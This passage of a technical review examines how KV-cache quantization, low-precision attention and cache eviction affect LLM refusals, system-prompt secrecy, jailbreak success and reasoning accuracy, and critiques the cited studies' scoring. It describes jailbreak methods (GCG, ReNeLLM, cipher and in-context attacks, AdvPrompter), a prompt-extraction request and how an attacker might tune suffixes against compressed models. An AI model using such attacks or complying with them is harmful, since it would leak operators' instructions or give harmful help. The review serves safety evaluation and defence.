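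The remedies take more memory than Xu and colleagues report. They put the overhead at 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, relative to a cache quantized throughout, but these figures are the shares of layers kept in 16 bits (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). Each protected layer in Qwen takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so the cache grows by 21%, which still seems worthwhile. Phi's cache triples, from 3 bits per number to an average of 9.1. A uniform 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it lost only 0.6% of Phi's refusals. The 3% overhead quoted for groups of 64 is also too low for a quantized cache, because it is a share of a 16-bit one. It amounts to half a bit per number, which adds 12.5% to a 4-bit cache and 25% to a 2-bit one.

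PCR is also a weaker guide than its reported record suggests. Xu and colleagues state that it predicted the right direction for every model, but in their tests of KIVI, for example, finer scales never increased the flip rate, so a developer who always predicted an improvement would have done equally well. PCR was less reliable for predicting the size of the improvement. At 2 bits, KIVI reduced Gemma's losses from 91.8% to 2.9%, but DeepSeek's only from 85.3% to 66.4%, although DeepSeek had the second-highest PCR of the models in that test. PCR is also undefined when a sample contains no flips, which was the case at Gemma's worst layer for 96% of random samples of 20 AdvBench refusals.

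Another approach is to rotate the vectors before rounding them. A Hadamard rotation mixes the channels so that a single value of 100 becomes, say, 64 values of magnitude 12.5, which fit a shared grid much better. At 2 bits, this cut Gemma's losses from 91.7% to zero and Mistral's from 80.2% to 47.3%. Qwen's rose from 80.2% to 92.4%, but the 2-bit cache had already damaged Qwen too badly for the difference to mean much.

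### Speculative decoding with a quantized target cache

Xu and colleagues tested whether an operator using speculative decoding could detect a damaged target model from a rise in mismatches between its output and the draft model's. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft for Qwen-2.5-7B. They quantized only the target model's cache and decoded greedily, with up to five draft tokens per round.

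| Target model's cache | Refusals on 19 harmful requests | Draft tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.2% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8 bits | 57.9% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4 bits | 0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 bits | 0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

They conclude that speed and acceptance stayed within plausible ranges and gave no warning. This is overstated for the 4-bit cache, where speed fell by a third and acceptance by 15 percentage points. An operator would notice those drops when comparing with the previous day. The 3-bit cache is a better example of an undetected failure, since both figures looked normal while the model refused nothing. Acceptance measures only how closely the draft and target models agree, and a broken target model that repeats itself may be easy to predict.

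The result with a 16-bit cache is also suspicious, because the model refused 12 of the 19 requests under speculative decoding but 18 of them in the main experiment. Under the exact rule, only rounding should make the two results differ, and six changed refusals in 19 is far more than rounding caused in Kadadekar's tests. Either the speculative program had a fault or the scoring differed. The collapse at 4 and 3 bits is too large for this discrepancy to explain, and it is what the exactness proof predicts for a target model with a damaged cache.

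### Low-precision arithmetic inside attention

A quantized cache takes up less memory and less time to read. In the experiments above, the program converted the stored numbers back to 16 bits before using them, so the multiplications were no faster. Quantized attention speeds up the multiplications. Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ZYFA* that recent GPUs can perform FP8 matrix operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones, but they found that the softmax and other steps keep real kernels well below that limit. A server can use either technique without the other.

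Attention involves two large matrix products. The first multiplies queries by keys to get the scores, which the softmax turns into weights, and the second multiplies the weights by the values. FlashAttention-3 can do both products in FP8. The SageAttention series began by using 8-bit integers (INT8) for the first product. *SageAttention3* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version, which is designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and does both products in a 4-bit floating-point format, FP4. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, it ran five times as fast as the fastest FlashAttention available for that card.

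INT8 quantization divides each block of numbers by a step size, which is the block's largest absolute value divided by 127, and rounds the results to integers. When keys share a large common component, this rounding can blur the differences between them. If a channel holds 100, 101 and 102 for three tokens, the step size is 0.8, almost as large as the differences between the tokens. SageAttention therefore subtracts the average key before quantizing, which is called smoothing. This leaves −1, 0 and 1, and reduces the step size to 0.008. Smoothing does not reduce accuracy, because subtracting the same vector from every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels.

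SageAttention2 also smooths the queries by subtracting each block's average query. This subtraction changes some scores more than others, and the softmax can't cancel an uneven change, so the kernel has to multiply the average query by the keys separately and add the result back.

The softmax weights need different treatment. Because block-wise attention subtracts the highest score so far, the weights lie between 0 and 1, and many are tiny. FP8 in the e4m3 format rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero. FlashAttention-3 multiplies the weights by 256 before rounding them and divides the output by 256 at the end, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.000004.

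FP4 can represent only 15 values, so Zhang, Wei and colleagues give every group of 16 numbers its own FP8 scale, in the e4m3 format. For softmax weights, those scales would all be below 0.167 and use only a small part of the format's range. Their method, SageAttention3, therefore enlarges each row of weights before quantizing it, so that the row's maximum is 2,688, the largest FP4 value (6) times the largest e4m3 value (448).

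### When attention sinks push weights to zero

Many models give very high attention scores to the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks. Lau (2026), in *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention*, worked out why this can ruin FP8 attention. A kernel that reads the text from the beginning processes the sinks first, so its running maximum score is high from then on. A later token whose score is 8 below that maximum gets a weight of exp(−8), about 0.0003, which FP8 rounds to zero.

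One such token hardly matters, but thousands of them together can receive much of the model's attention. In Lau's simulation of a 4,096-token text, sinks scored on average 7 above the other tokens. The ordinary tokens received 52% of the attention, and FP8 set 82% of their weights to zero. The kernel still counted those weights when it normalised the output, so the remaining weights did not make up for the missing contributions. With much stronger sinks, FP8 set nearly all the ordinary tokens' weights to zero, but those tokens received so little attention that the output barely changed.

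Either of two fixes is enough. The kernel can multiply the weights by 256, or it can read the blocks from the end of the text so that it processes the sinks last. At a gap of 7, each fix cut the squared error in the output to about 30% of its former size for 4,096 tokens and to about 10% for 16,384 tokens.

FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 already used both. SageAttention2 and a kernel in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM read forwards and multiply by 448. This also prevents the collapse, but the error is 10% to 15% larger than with a factor of 256. An attention library that Lau works on had used no scaling, and adopted the factor of 256 as a result. Two kernels described as FP8 attention can therefore process the same text quite differently.

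Lau used random data and kept the queries, keys and values in full precision to isolate this one effect. In a real kernel those inputs are also in FP8, and Lau warns that their error may dominate. Anthony and colleagues examined three full models on an AMD chip and found that most of the error did come from rounding the inputs. Rotating the queries and keys roughly halved this input error with almost no overhead, since applying the same rotation to both leaves their product unchanged.

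### What near-lossless rests on

Anthony and colleagues use a sensible standard for deciding whether FP8 attention is as good as 16-bit attention. They measure how far apart a model's output distributions are under two correct 16-bit kernels that differ only in rounding. An FP8 kernel passes if it stays within that distance of the 16-bit model. On Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, FP8 attention failed even when 90% of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) ran in 16 bits, and that mixture was no faster than 16-bit attention. So on these models FP8 attention alters the output more than the ordinary rounding differences that changed few refusals in Kadadekar's batching study.

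Users may not notice this, and many operators would accept the small loss of accuracy that Kübler and colleagues measured with 8-bit attention and an 8-bit cache. But claims of losslessness need careful reading. *SageAttention3* describes fine-tuning with a separate 8-bit attention method as lossless, but models pretrained with that method learned more slowly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared ways of scaling FP4 attention on a video model, so their results give little indication of how a chatbot would behave.

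None of these three attention-kernel studies reports a refusal or jailbreak test. Results for quantized caches can't substitute for one, because the kernels' smoothing and finer scales may preserve the keys more accurately than vLLM's FP8 cache did, but FP8 attention rounds the queries and softmax weights as well as the keys and values. Qwen-2.5-7B would be the obvious model to test first, since an e4m3 cache alone turned 7 of its 99 refusals into compliance. A useful test would keep the cache in 16 bits, change only the attention kernel, and count flips between refusal and compliance in both directions on harmful and harmless prompts.

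## Experiments on dropping entries from the cache

Unlike quantization, eviction can remove a whole instruction from the cache, and the model may then stop following it. Researchers have shown this clearly for instructions to keep a system prompt secret. The evidence on refusals and jailbreaks is more mixed, partly because some studies score replies with keyword rules that count unusually worded refusals as compliance.

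### How a program decides what to drop

The simplest policies choose which entries to keep by position. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent tokens ruins a model's predictions as soon as the first tokens are dropped. On the text of a book, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

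The meaning of the first four tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced them. Tokens in these positions act as attention sinks: they absorb attention that must be assigned somewhere when no earlier token is relevant. StreamingLLM, the policy Xiao and colleagues propose, always keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones.

Other policies estimate which tokens the model will need. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *H2O* that, in most layers, over 95% of attention weights were less than a hundredth of the largest weight in their row. Their policy, H2O, keeps a running total of the attention each token has received and drops the token with the lowest total when the cache is full. Suppose the cache has room for three tokens, whose totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. A fourth token arrives and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and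 gives itself 0.5. The totals are now 2.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, so H2O drops the third token. The model can't attend to that token again, even if it needs it later. H2O also reserves part of the cache for recent tokens, which have had little time to accumulate attention.

SnapKV selects which entries to keep at the end of prefill. According to *ECOKV* (2026), it adds up the attention that the last few tokens of the prompt, called the observation window, give to each earlier token. Each attention head then keeps the entries with the highest sums. SnapKV also pools the scores of neighbouring tokens, so it tends to keep short passages instead of isolated tokens. Two other policies, TOVA and K-Norm, are simpler. TOVA drops the tokens that receive the least attention from the last token, and K-Norm drops those with the longest key vectors, which usually receive little attention.

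Policies that need attention scores are hard to run on real servers. As NVIDIA explains in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, FlashAttention never writes the scores to GPU memory. Servers also divide the cache into blocks and can reuse a block only when it is empty. If a block holds 16 tokens and a policy drops 70% of tokens at random, only about one block in 300 will be empty. StreamingLLM avoids both problems because it needs no scores and drops one long run of tokens, but it is also one of the policies most likely to delete a safety instruction.

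### How an early safety instruction disappears

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of safety instructions, 3,000 tokens of retrieved documents and a 50-token question, in that order, and StreamingLLM keeps 1,024 tokens. The cache then holds the first four tokens of the safety instructions, the last 970 tokens of the documents and the whole question. StreamingLLM drops the other 96 tokens of the safety instructions.

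H2O and SnapKV could in principle keep the instructions, but both tend to keep later text instead. Tokens usually attend most to nearby tokens, so early text gets little attention from the end of a long prompt. SnapKV selects entries by the attention they get from an observation window in the user's question, so it may drop a rule about weapons or privacy that is unrelated to that question.

Instructions can still have some influence after their cache entries are evicted if eviction happens after prefill, because the model has already computed the question's keys and values using the full prompt. Much less of this influence remains if a server compresses a system prompt once and reuses the compressed version for every user, because the model then processes each question without the deleted entries.

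### When the system prompt leaks

Chen, Geh and colleagues studied system prompts that a server compresses in advance. They tested five policies (StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm) on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their 541 prompts came from a version of IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required language.

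Each system prompt had two parts. The defence told the model not to disclose its instructions and to reply "I can't assist with that request" if anyone asked for them. The directive contained the IFEval instructions. The researchers compressed the system prompt and then either gave the model an ordinary task or asked it to repeat all previous instructions. They measured leakage as the number of words in the longest series that appeared in the same order in the directive and the reply, divided by the number of words in the directive. A reply that repeated six words of a ten-word directive in order would score 0.6.

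When the defence came first, both models leaked little under light compression. Leakage rose as compression increased, most sharply with StreamingLLM. Most policies still had little effect on how well the models followed the directive, so a developer who tested only task performance would have seen almost no sign of the leakage.

At very high compression, leakage fell again, but only because the models had lost too much of the directive to repeat it. Leakage was therefore worst at moderate compression, and a developer who tested only the lightest and heaviest settings could miss the problem.

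The main cause was that the policies dropped far more of the defence than of the directive. StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV all favoured whichever instruction came last. Putting the defence after the directive therefore helps to protect it, but when the researchers tried this order, the models quickly became worse at following the directive.

Of the other two policies, TOVA kept more of the defence whichever part came first, perhaps because the defence was written as a string of commands. K-Norm dropped similar shares of both parts, but the model still leaked a lot, so dropping equal shares does not prevent leaks if the policy drops the wrong words.

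These results come from a plain request to repeat the instructions, with no jailbreak, so a determined attacker might do better. Instructions can also leak without compression. In a further test with system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, a more strongly worded defence failed even with the full cache.

### Giving each instruction its share

Chen, Geh and colleagues propose fair eviction, which drops the same fraction of every instruction. If the cache has room for b of the prompt's n tokens, an instruction of length m keeps

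b × m / n

of them. The original policy then chooses which tokens to keep within each instruction. For policies that use attention, only attention from the same instruction counts, so a later instruction can't push out an earlier one.

Suppose a defence of 80 tokens precedes a directive of 40, and the cache can hold 60. Ordinary StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 56, so it retains the whole directive but only 20 tokens of the defence. The fair version keeps about half of each.

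A second remedy is a whitelist of tokens that the policy may never drop. The researchers whitelisted the words that tell the model not to disclose its instructions and how to reply instead. The table gives their combined score for each remedy, the average of the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.22 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 and accuracy stayed the same. The scores are averages for systems that dropped 40% to 70% of the entries.

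| Policy | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen | Whitelist, Llama | Whitelist, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Fair eviction helped StreamingLLM most, as expected, since StreamingLLM had one of the strongest biases. The gains from fair eviction for TOVA, and for H2O on Llama, were no larger than their stated uncertainty. The whitelist worked better than fair eviction for most policies on Qwen, but it takes manual effort, and beyond 70% compression the protected words no longer fit in the cache.

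Both remedies require the program to identify where each instruction begins and ends. That is easy for a system prompt the operator wrote, but much harder for a long conversation that keeps gaining text from users and documents. An operator can also exempt the safety instructions from compression, which takes little memory if they are short. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, cite a report that does something similar. In *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression* (2025), Gupta found that eviction reduced safety, and that keeping the tokens that state the policy pinned in the cache limited the loss.

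### Refusals that a keyword rule misses

Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training and may do so without any instruction, which makes refusal different from keeping a system prompt secret. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested whether eviction weakens refusal. Each prompt contained safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then one of 200 harmful requests. After prefill, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model replied to each prompt twice, once with its full cache and once with only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the entries.

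Refusals fell from 98.0% before eviction to 80.5% after it when counted with a keyword rule. On the same replies, the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model that labels replies to harmful requests, gave refusal rates of 99.0% before eviction and 99.5% after. A third judge, a small Llama model, also showed no fall. Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic stayed at 50%.

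A person then read 56 replies on which the keyword rule and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53 (94.6%). Most were soft refusals, in which the model gave no harmful help but didn't use a standard phrase such as "I cannot". One example would be a reply that only urged the user to talk to a counsellor. A second person labelled 30 of the cases and agreed with the first on 28.

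The table shows refusal rates in percent with the full cache and with 30% of it. Every row except SnapKV's uses the same position-based eviction.

| Setting | Keyword rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.0 → 80.5 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no system prompt | 99.0 → 79.0 | 99.5 → 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights | 99.0 → 87.5 | 99.5 → 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0 → 98.0 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
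| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 98.0 → 96.5 | 99.5 → 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0 → 39.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0 → 86.5 | 97.0 → 92.5 |

The most striking result was for Llama, where refusals collapsed according to the keyword rule but did not change according to the classifier. An operator who relied on keywords would have raised a false alarm.

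The fall in keyword refusals depended on the length of the prompt. There was no fall without filler, and with 512 tokens of filler the fall was three points, which could be chance. Losing the safety instructions did not cause the fall, because it was slightly larger in prompts without them. Keeping the first 64 tokens in the cache instead of the first four raised the keyword refusal rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and keeping 128 gave no further improvement.

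This suggests why eviction did so much more damage to the defences in the leakage study. Eviction can remove a rule about keeping the system prompt secret, because the rule exists only in the prompt, but it doesn't change the model's weights, where a trained habit of refusing is stored.

The study's title is a little too reassuring, however. On the official HarmBench requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, so harmful answers rose from 3.0% to 7.5%. The reported p-value of 0.035 corresponds to 12 refusals becoming harmful answers and three harmful answers becoming refusals. One such result among nine comparisons could be chance, but all five changes that the classifier recorded with 4-bit weights were towards harmful answers, as were all four without a system prompt. These tests reused the same prompts, so they are not independent, but a small real loss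 of refusals seems more likely than none.

Keyword scoring also matters for results on other accelerations. In Kadadekar's batching study, much of the apparent excess of changed refusals disappeared after a person checked the labels. Xu and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to score responses generated with quantized caches, and the study of relaxed acceptance used GPT-4o-mini, so soft refusals are less likely to explain the losses in those two studies. Ni and Lao's *AnchorKV* (2026) relies on keyword scoring for its main finding that eviction makes jailbreaks more successful.

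### Eviction as an accidental defence

Before that finding, other researchers had used eviction to stop jailbreaks. *RobustKV*, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, starts from the observation that many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with text that draws the model's attention away from the request's tokens. As Ni and Lao describe it, RobustKV drops the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention scores at every head, which tends to remove the request and leave the text around it. An attacker could write a prompt that draws more attention to the request, but the model would then be more likely to refuse it as harmful.

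In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary compression can have the same effect by accident. They tested 50 harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak on four 7-billion-parameter models. GCG adds a suffix optimised to make the model comply. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and hides it in another task, and the Caesar attack writes it in a simple cipher. The in-context attack (ICA) includes examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Keyword scoring had produced many false positives under compression, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies and counted only the maximum score of 10 as a success.

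The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first with the full cache and then with SnapKV.

| Attack | Entries kept | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 128 | 54 → 32 | 86 → 80 | not tested | not tested |
| ReNeLLM | 32 | 27 → 0 | 82 → 32 | 90 → 30 | 78 → 24 |
| ReNeLLM | 256 | 27 → 2 | 82 → 78 | 90 → 82 | 78 → 74 |
| Caesar cipher | 10% | 42 → 40 | 82 → 10 | 54 → 22 | 92 → 22 |
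| Caesar cipher | 50% | 42 → 50 | 82 → 70 | 54 → 32 | 92 → 78 |
| ICA | 512 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 50 | 80 → 88 | 0 → 2 |

Most of the large falls in attack success occurred when SnapKV kept very few cache entries. Keeping 256 entries instead of 32 restored most of ReNeLLM's success on three of the four models. The remaining differences of four to eight percentage points are only two to four replies out of 50.

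An attack can also fail without the model refusing. A model that has lost 90% of a coded message may be unable to decode it. It would then fail on harmless coded messages too, so the failed attack would reflect lost ability rather than improved safety.

The GCG result is weak evidence of robustness for another reason. The attacker optimised the suffixes on the uncompressed model, and Ma and colleagues attribute part of the attack's failure to the mismatch between that model and the compressed one. An attacker who knew about the compression could try candidate suffixes on a compressed model and keep the ones that worked. Ni and Lao report that Jiang and colleagues found SnapKV barely changed GCG's success at typical compression rates, so operators should not rely on compression to block the attack.

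### When merging entries weakens refusals

A related method, CAM, merges the values of the tokens it is about to drop into tokens that it keeps. This is meant to lose less information than plain eviction, but it made Llama 2 vulnerable to the in-context attack. The attack never succeeded with the full cache, but it succeeded on 34% of requests with CAM and 512 entries. On Vicuna, which is based on Llama, the success rate rose from 50% to 72%, while on Mistral and Qwen it barely changed. With SnapKV, the attack still never succeeded on Llama 2.

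Ma and colleagues traced the failure to the model's first two layers, where CAM piled the values of many tokens onto a few. Merging in the first layer alone raised the success rate to 6%, and merging in the first two raised it to 34%. Their remedy, Safe-CAM, makes an attention head less likely to merge the more it has merged already. It divides the usual probability of merging by

1 + 0.1 × (number of merges so far).

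With this change, the success rate on Llama 2 returned to zero.

Ordinary quality tests would have revealed that something was wrong. On a multi-document question-answering test, Llama 2 scored 31.3 with the full cache, 2.0 with CAM and 26.2 with Safe-CAM. The loss of refusals was therefore part of a much broader decline in performance, as it was for Qwen-2.5-7B with a quantized cache.

### Whether eviction makes jailbreaks easier

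The strongest evidence that eviction itself helps attackers comes from Ni and Lao. They used FastKV, which processes all tokens up to a chosen layer and then passes only the tokens with the highest attention scores to later layers. They attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write fluent jailbreaks. With Llama as the second model, keeping 25% of the tokens raised the attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6%. With a Mistral model, the rate rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. These are averages over ten random seeds, so chance can't easily explain the second result.

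The scoring might explain the 33-point rise, though. The keyword rule counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. Ni and Lao mention that compression sometimes made the model list mental-health resources unrelated to the request. The rule would have counted such a reply as a successful attack unless it also contained an apology or a phrase like "I cannot". In the soft-refusal study, a smaller Llama model's keyword refusal rate fell by 57 points, more than the whole rise here, without the model giving any more harmful answers.

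The rise may be real, because the keyword rule went wrong in the soft-refusal study only when the prompts were long, and AdvPrompter's prompts are usually short. A classifier or a person would have to check the replies to find out how many contained harmful help.

Ni and Lao's remedy, AnchorKV, changes which tokens FastKV keeps. They subtracted the average key vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones at layer 15, which gave a direction associated with harm. It separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. At inference, AnchorKV lowers the score of tokens whose keys point in this direction:

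score = a − λ × ā × h,

where a is the token's attention score, ā is the average attention score, h is how far the token's harm measure exceeds a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt.

| Setting | Attack success rate | Average score on long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FastKV alone (λ = 0) | 68% | 47.6 |
| λ = 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
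| λ = 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| λ = 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| λ = 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

With the full cache, the model scored 49.2 on the long-text tasks, so at λ = 10 the penalty lowered the score less than FastKV did. At very high values of λ, the attacks succeeded more often than without the penalty. Ni and Lao attribute this to losing too much of the prompt's content, but the keyword rule could also have counted any irrelevant or confused replies as successes.

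Ni and Lao argue that FastKV drops the harmful words that would have triggered a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with their remedy, because AnchorKV makes tokens associated with harm even more likely to be dropped. AnchorKV may work more like RobustKV, by hiding the request from the model. If so, the model might also refuse harmless prompts that it can no longer read properly, and neither attack success nor scores on long-text tasks would reveal this. To build their harm direction, Ni and Lao had a language model write a harmless version of each harmful request, such as one for a script that patches security flaws instead of exploiting them. Running those harmless versions through AnchorKV and counting the refusals would test this directly.

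## Measured effects on reasoning

Reasoning models are a hard test for any acceleration because their thinking often runs to thousands of tokens. If rounding had a one in 2,000 chance of reversing a near-tie at each token, a 200-token reply would change about 10% of the time and a 10,000-token reply more than 99% of the time. The model also depends on its own earlier steps. If it works out at token 500 that x is 7 and relies on that result at token 8,000, the keys and values for that step must still be in the cache and accurate enough to use.

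### Rounding changes single scores but not the average

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They also tested two ordinary chat models of similar size. The problems came from AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 easier ones) and three levels of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and repeated every run at three numerical precisions (bf16, fp16 and fp32).

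The table gives the standard deviation of AIME accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, followed by the average standard deviation of reply length for the same problem, in tokens.

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, reasoning | 9.2 / 9,190 | 5.7 / 5,990 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.6 / 9,349 | 6.0 / 7,822 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 1.7 / 211 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 0 |
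| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 1.9 / 119 | 1.3 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

The chat models could write at most 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models 32,768, which explains some of the difference in length. The paper's abstract describes the largest figures as a 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst settings is wider. On A100 GPUs alone, the Qwen reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in bf16, and 13 every time in fp32.

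Accuracy varies less on a larger test set. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, even though its replies differed between settings on 99.6% of the problems.

Using bf16 makes a single greedy score unreliable, but it does not make the model worse at mathematics. A researcher who compares one greedy AIME run with an acceleration and one without it could see a difference of five problems from rounding alone. But when Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the Qwen model's average score was between 54.2% and 55.2% in bf16, depending on the setting, and between 53.4% and 55.6% in fp32. The Llama model averaged 1.2 points lower in bf16 than in fp32 on AIME, but 1.0 point higher on MATH500.

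Running everything in fp32 removes most of the variation but doubles memory use and inference time. The researchers propose an alternative, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and with it the Qwen model again solved 13 AIME problems in all six settings tested. They report no speed for LayerCast, but it is unlikely to save much time because it still does all its arithmetic in fp32.

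### Reasoning with a low-precision cache

Cache quantization can cause a real loss of accuracy. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on AIME, MATH500, school mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. They quantized the cache with two methods: QuaRot, which rotates the vectors and then uses one scale for each group of channels within a token, and a simplified version of KVQuant, which scales each key channel separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

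| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits, QuaRot | 4 bits, KVQuant | 3 bits, QuaRot | 3 bits, KVQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 2.5 | 47.4 | 3.5 | 37.7 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 6.3 | 61.6 | 5.6 | 58.3 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 |

With 4 bits, the two larger models lost less than one point under either method. The two smaller models kept most of their accuracy with KVQuant and almost none with QuaRot. Liu, Sun and colleagues trace the collapse to huge outliers that a bias term adds to the keys and values. Their version of KVQuant avoids the outliers by quantizing the keys and values before the model adds the bias. Qwen-2.5-7B, which lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, belongs to the same family and also has large outliers. The two failures may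 have a common cause, but nobody has tested the same model for both.

The way a model learned to reason may matter too. With a 3-bit cache, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8.3 points on AIME, but QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 16.7.

A 4-bit cache barely changed the length of the reasoning. More aggressive settings, such as 3-bit weights, made it longer, especially in the smallest model. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports a more general problem in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, where low-bit quantization often adds steps and makes them more repetitive. The two studies' results are consistent for severe quantization but differ for mild settings, so an operator would have to measure reasoning length for the particular model.

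### Dropping entries while the model reasons

Eviction during reasoning usually does more damage, because the program drops the model's own working. In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on eight benchmarks, with the cache limited to between 128 and 512 tokens. They used greedy decoding and 100 questions per benchmark for each of two random seeds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. SnapKV normally compresses only the prompt, so the researchers extended it to compress the reasoning at regular intervals.

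| Policy | School mathematics, 128 tokens | School mathematics, 512 tokens | MATH500, 128 tokens | MATH500, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 81 | 81 | 47 | 47 |
| SnapKV, extended | 80 | 78 | 43 | 45 |
| H2O | 33 | 64 | 20 | 31 |
| StreamingLLM | 7 | 59 | 2 | 35 |
| R-KV | 2 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| K-Norm | 0 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

The study that reported SnapKV's apparently excellent result cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46% on MATH500 with a full cache, whereas Yuan and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens, measured about 84% for the same model. Many replies must therefore have hit the limit before reaching an answer. The limit also hides much of any increase in reply length. With K-Norm, the Llama model's replies averaged 2,001 tokens, close to the maximum, compared with 1,727 for the full cache.

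R-KV's low scores also need some caution, because Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues wrote their own implementation and used very small caches. R-KV evicts redundant tokens from a reasoning model's cache. *R-KV* (2025) reports that the method keeps nearly all of a model's accuracy with 10% of the cache, and a later study found it about as accurate as SnapKV.

In tests that allowed longer replies, *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) found that R-KV at a 25% compression rate lengthened the average MATH500 reply from 3,269 to 4,538 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 4,410 to 7,892 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. About 80% of the compressed replies at that rate were longer than the full-cache ones, so a few very long replies do not explain the increase.

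*Lil* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the extra text in replies from three models on 200 problems from each of three mathematics tests. It compared five methods that let each new token attend to only part of the earlier text. Replies grew by up to 90%, and the true increase could be larger because the experiment stopped any reply at twice the full-attention length. The longer replies shrank much more when compressed with LZ77, the algorithm behind common file-compression tools, which means that much of the added text was repetition. Some models lost an intermediate result and tried to derive it again. Others reached the right answer but kept checking it and continued as if they had not yet answered.

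Methods that keep every cache entry and select which ones to read were more accurate than those that discard entries, but they save no memory. It also matters which entries are discarded. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that dropping a small number of unusually large value vectors sends models into repetitive loops, and that protecting these vectors helps prevent this.

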